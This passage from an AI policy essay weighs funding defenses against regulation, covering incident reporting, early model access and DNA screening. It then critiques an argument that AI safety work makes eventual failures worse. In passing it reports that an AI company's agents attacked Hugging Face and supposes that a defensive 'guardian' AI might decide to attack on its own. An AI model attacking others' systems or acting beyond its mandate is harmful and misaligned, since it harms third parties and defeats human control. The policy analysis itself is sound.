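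The organizations with the weakest defenses also tend to have the least money. Narayanan and Kapoor list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among them. If a school cannot afford good security, an attacker could use its computers to reach its suppliers and pupils' families.

All this is a good reason for governments to pay for defense, but their record is poor. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 report, convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, which warned that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy. The report put the cost of adequate preparation at $1–2 per person per year in most countries. At that rate, a country with 50 million people and a $2 trillion economy would spend at most $100 million a year to prepare for a pandemic that could cost it $100 billion. If such a pandemic came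 only once in 200 years, the expected loss would still be $500 million a year, so preparation that prevented a fifth of that loss would pay for itself.

Yet most governments did not prepare for pandemics. At least 11 high-level panels have recommended ways to do so since the 2009 flu pandemic, but governments never carried out most of the recommendations. Narayanan and Kapoor think voters reward politicians more for relief after a disaster than for preparing for one. RAND suggests that the ability to manage AI risk could give a country an advantage over its rivals, which politicians may find a more persuasive reason to prepare.

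### Rules that defense may need

A plan that relies mainly on defense may still need some rules, because defenders depend on people who have little reason to help them. Governments could get some of that help with money or contracts instead of rules.

| What defenders need | A rule that could provide it | Funding or a contract instead |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt news of attacks | AI companies must report serious incidents within days | Government customers and insurers require reports from the companies they deal with |
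| Early access to new models | Developers must let defenders use a model before its release | Governments pay for programs like Project Glasswing |
| Fast repairs | Software makers must fix serious flaws, and essential services must install the fixes, by a deadline | Grants for volunteer programmers and rewards for people who report flaws |
| Screening of DNA orders | Every seller must screen its orders | Public laboratories buy only from sellers that screen |

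Incident reports matter because others can use what one victim learned to protect themselves. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face did not realize they were investigating the same attack. The FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced this summer, would require incident reports and create an emergency power to shut systems down. But Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI #179 Part 2* that enforcement would depend on a single Commerce Department official. If that official did nothing, the states could not step in, because the bill would permanently override their laws.

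Contracts seem good enough for early access, since a developer can choose trustworthy partners, and Anthropic has already done so without a law. Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, argues for wider access, though he has a commercial interest in the question. Voluntary access leaves each company free to favor its own customers or end the program.

Paying for some repairs may work better than requiring them by law. A volunteer who could be fined for fixing a flaw too slowly might abandon the program, though this objection doesn't apply to large software makers. Payment also can't guarantee that a business installs an update, so legal deadlines may be the only way to get hospitals and power companies to stop running software with old flaws.

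Contracts fall short most clearly in DNA screening. If 95 of 100 sellers agree to screen orders, a terrorist can buy from one of the other five, so screening works only if nearly every seller takes part. Early access still helps if only 95 of 100 defenders sign up, because each participant protects itself. Rules are therefore most useful where an attacker can seek out whoever refused to join.

Some people worry more about how governments would use new powers. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, writes that giving everyone access to superintelligence would erode the state's monopoly on violence, but that many people find the most likely government responses almost as appalling. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, try to avoid this problem by favoring measures that cost little if the danger never materializes and that don't create a regulator likely to misuse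 its power. Funding for resilience fits those criteria well. An air filter reduces ordinary flu even if no AI ever makes a virus, and the agency that pays for it gains no control over anyone's research.

Funding defense still requires a working government. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor write that resilience requires legislation, money, cooperation between agencies and early-warning systems, and they admit that the US federal government is not known for doing these things well. They think this partly explains why restrictions are tempting, since a president can impose some of them alone. They would rather improve ordinary policymaking than rely on a single barrier, which one cheaper training method could break.

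### Defenders who could become attackers

Making an AI better at defense can also make it better at attack. Project Glasswing uses Mythos to find software flaws, and the same skill makes Mythos good at exploiting them.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite a reassuring precedent: automated tools that find software flaws by feeding programs huge numbers of unusual inputs. These tools have been far better than people at finding flaws for years, and anyone could download them. They still became standard for defense, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. But an advanced AI might decide to attack someone, which these tools could not do, so the precedent is more useful for judging the risk from criminals with AI than the risk from a guardian AI.

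The added danger could cancel the benefit. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody else's AI causes a catastrophe, and a guardian would cut this to 6%. If the guardian has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe itself, the total risk becomes

1 − 0.94 × 0.95 ≈ 10.7%,

which is slightly worse than having no guardian. The guardian reduces the risk only if its own chance of causing a catastrophe is below about 4.3%. Nobody can measure such a chance today, so this is a serious objection to building a guardian quickly. Governments can pay for memory-safe software and air filters without settling the question.

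A company could also call its next frontier model "defensive" when it would have built the model anyway. The claim would be more convincing if the company agreed in advance to limit the model to defensive work and let outsiders check that it had.

### Whether safety makes the eventual failure worse

Partial protection may encourage people to take larger risks. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne develop a more radical version of this worry in *AI Safety*. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who, four feet up, asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so she would die instead of breaking a few bones.

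They think AI safety may have the same structure, and argue from four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time of the first failure.
4. You should not do something if you expect it to make things worse.

The argument's conclusion is that people should not make AI safer. "Failure" here means an event that kills at least 10,000 people. The paper presents the conclusion as a puzzle and invites readers to work out which premise is wrong, but describes the argument as surprisingly hard to defeat.

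Suppose, for example, that without safety measures AI fails early and kills 10,000 people. With them, it has a 90% chance of never failing and a 10% chance of failing later and killing 10 million. The safety measures then raise the expected number of deaths a hundredfold, from 10,000 to 1 million.

Cappelen and his coauthors give three reasons to expect failure however hard people try. Safety depends on fallible humans and machines. It also requires precision, whereas a powerful system can do damage almost at random. And even if protection and danger grow equally fast, danger will sometimes be ahead. These are good reasons to think the risk will never reach zero, but they do not make failure certain. If the risk stays at 1% a year, failure is almost inevitable in the long run, but if it starts at 1% and halves every year, the total risk never exceeds 2%.

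The comparison with climbing also fails because a climber who falls has to start again from the ground, while an AI accident does not erase the model or what its developers have learned. OpenAI released a new flagship model four months after its agents attacked Hugging Face. That attack killed nobody, so it was not a failure in the sense Cappelen and his coauthors use, but even a deadly accident would leave AI as capable as before. The later, larger failure could then still follow an early one.

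To see how much this matters, let x be the chance that safety measures prevent the disaster that would kill 10 million people. Let y be the chance that a smaller disaster shocks people into preventing it. The expected numbers of deaths are

with safety measures: (1 − x) × 10,000,000

without them: 10,000 + (1 − y) × 10,000,000.

If safety measures have a 30% chance of preventing a large disaster and a small disaster has a 20% chance of doing so, safety measures save about a million lives on average. If the small disaster's chance is 50%, going without safety measures saves about two million. So the argument for going without them succeeds only if a small disaster is more likely than safety work to prevent a large one. Covid gives little reason to expect that. It killed millions of people, and according to Narayanan and Kapoor, governments afterward funded only a fraction of the preparation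 that experts said was necessary. Incident reports also let people learn from attacks that kill nobody.

Cappelen and his coauthors consider a similar reply about learning from failure. They answer that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on all of them, but this is true only if each fall sends the climber back to the ground.

They also exempt many precautions. Locking your door does not produce more dangerous burglars, and they do not object to ordinary measures such as an antiviral drug unless these encourage faster AI development. Air filters and hospital backups are much more like door locks than like precautions that speed up development. A guardrail is closer to the second kind if it persuades a company to release an agent it would otherwise have kept in the laboratory.

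Even air filters could do harm if they made companies or governments careless. Suppose filters halve the deaths in an AI-caused pandemic, but companies that feel safer take more risks, and the chance of such a pandemic rises from 2% to 5%. Expected deaths would then rise by a quarter. A rule that kept the companies' safety requirements the same after the filters went in would preserve the whole benefit. This part of the objection is therefore much weaker against having both defense and rules than against replacing rules with defense.

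The story of the climber also leaves out the obvious option of persuading her to come down. Cappelen and his coauthors do mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their argument. In *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, an interview with Shapira, the AI policy researcher Stephen Casper supports pausing AI and also halting research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. He worries less about rogue AI than about a few companies having extremely powerful systems that obey them. His view is a reason to be wary of privately controlled guardian AIs, but not of better hospital backups.
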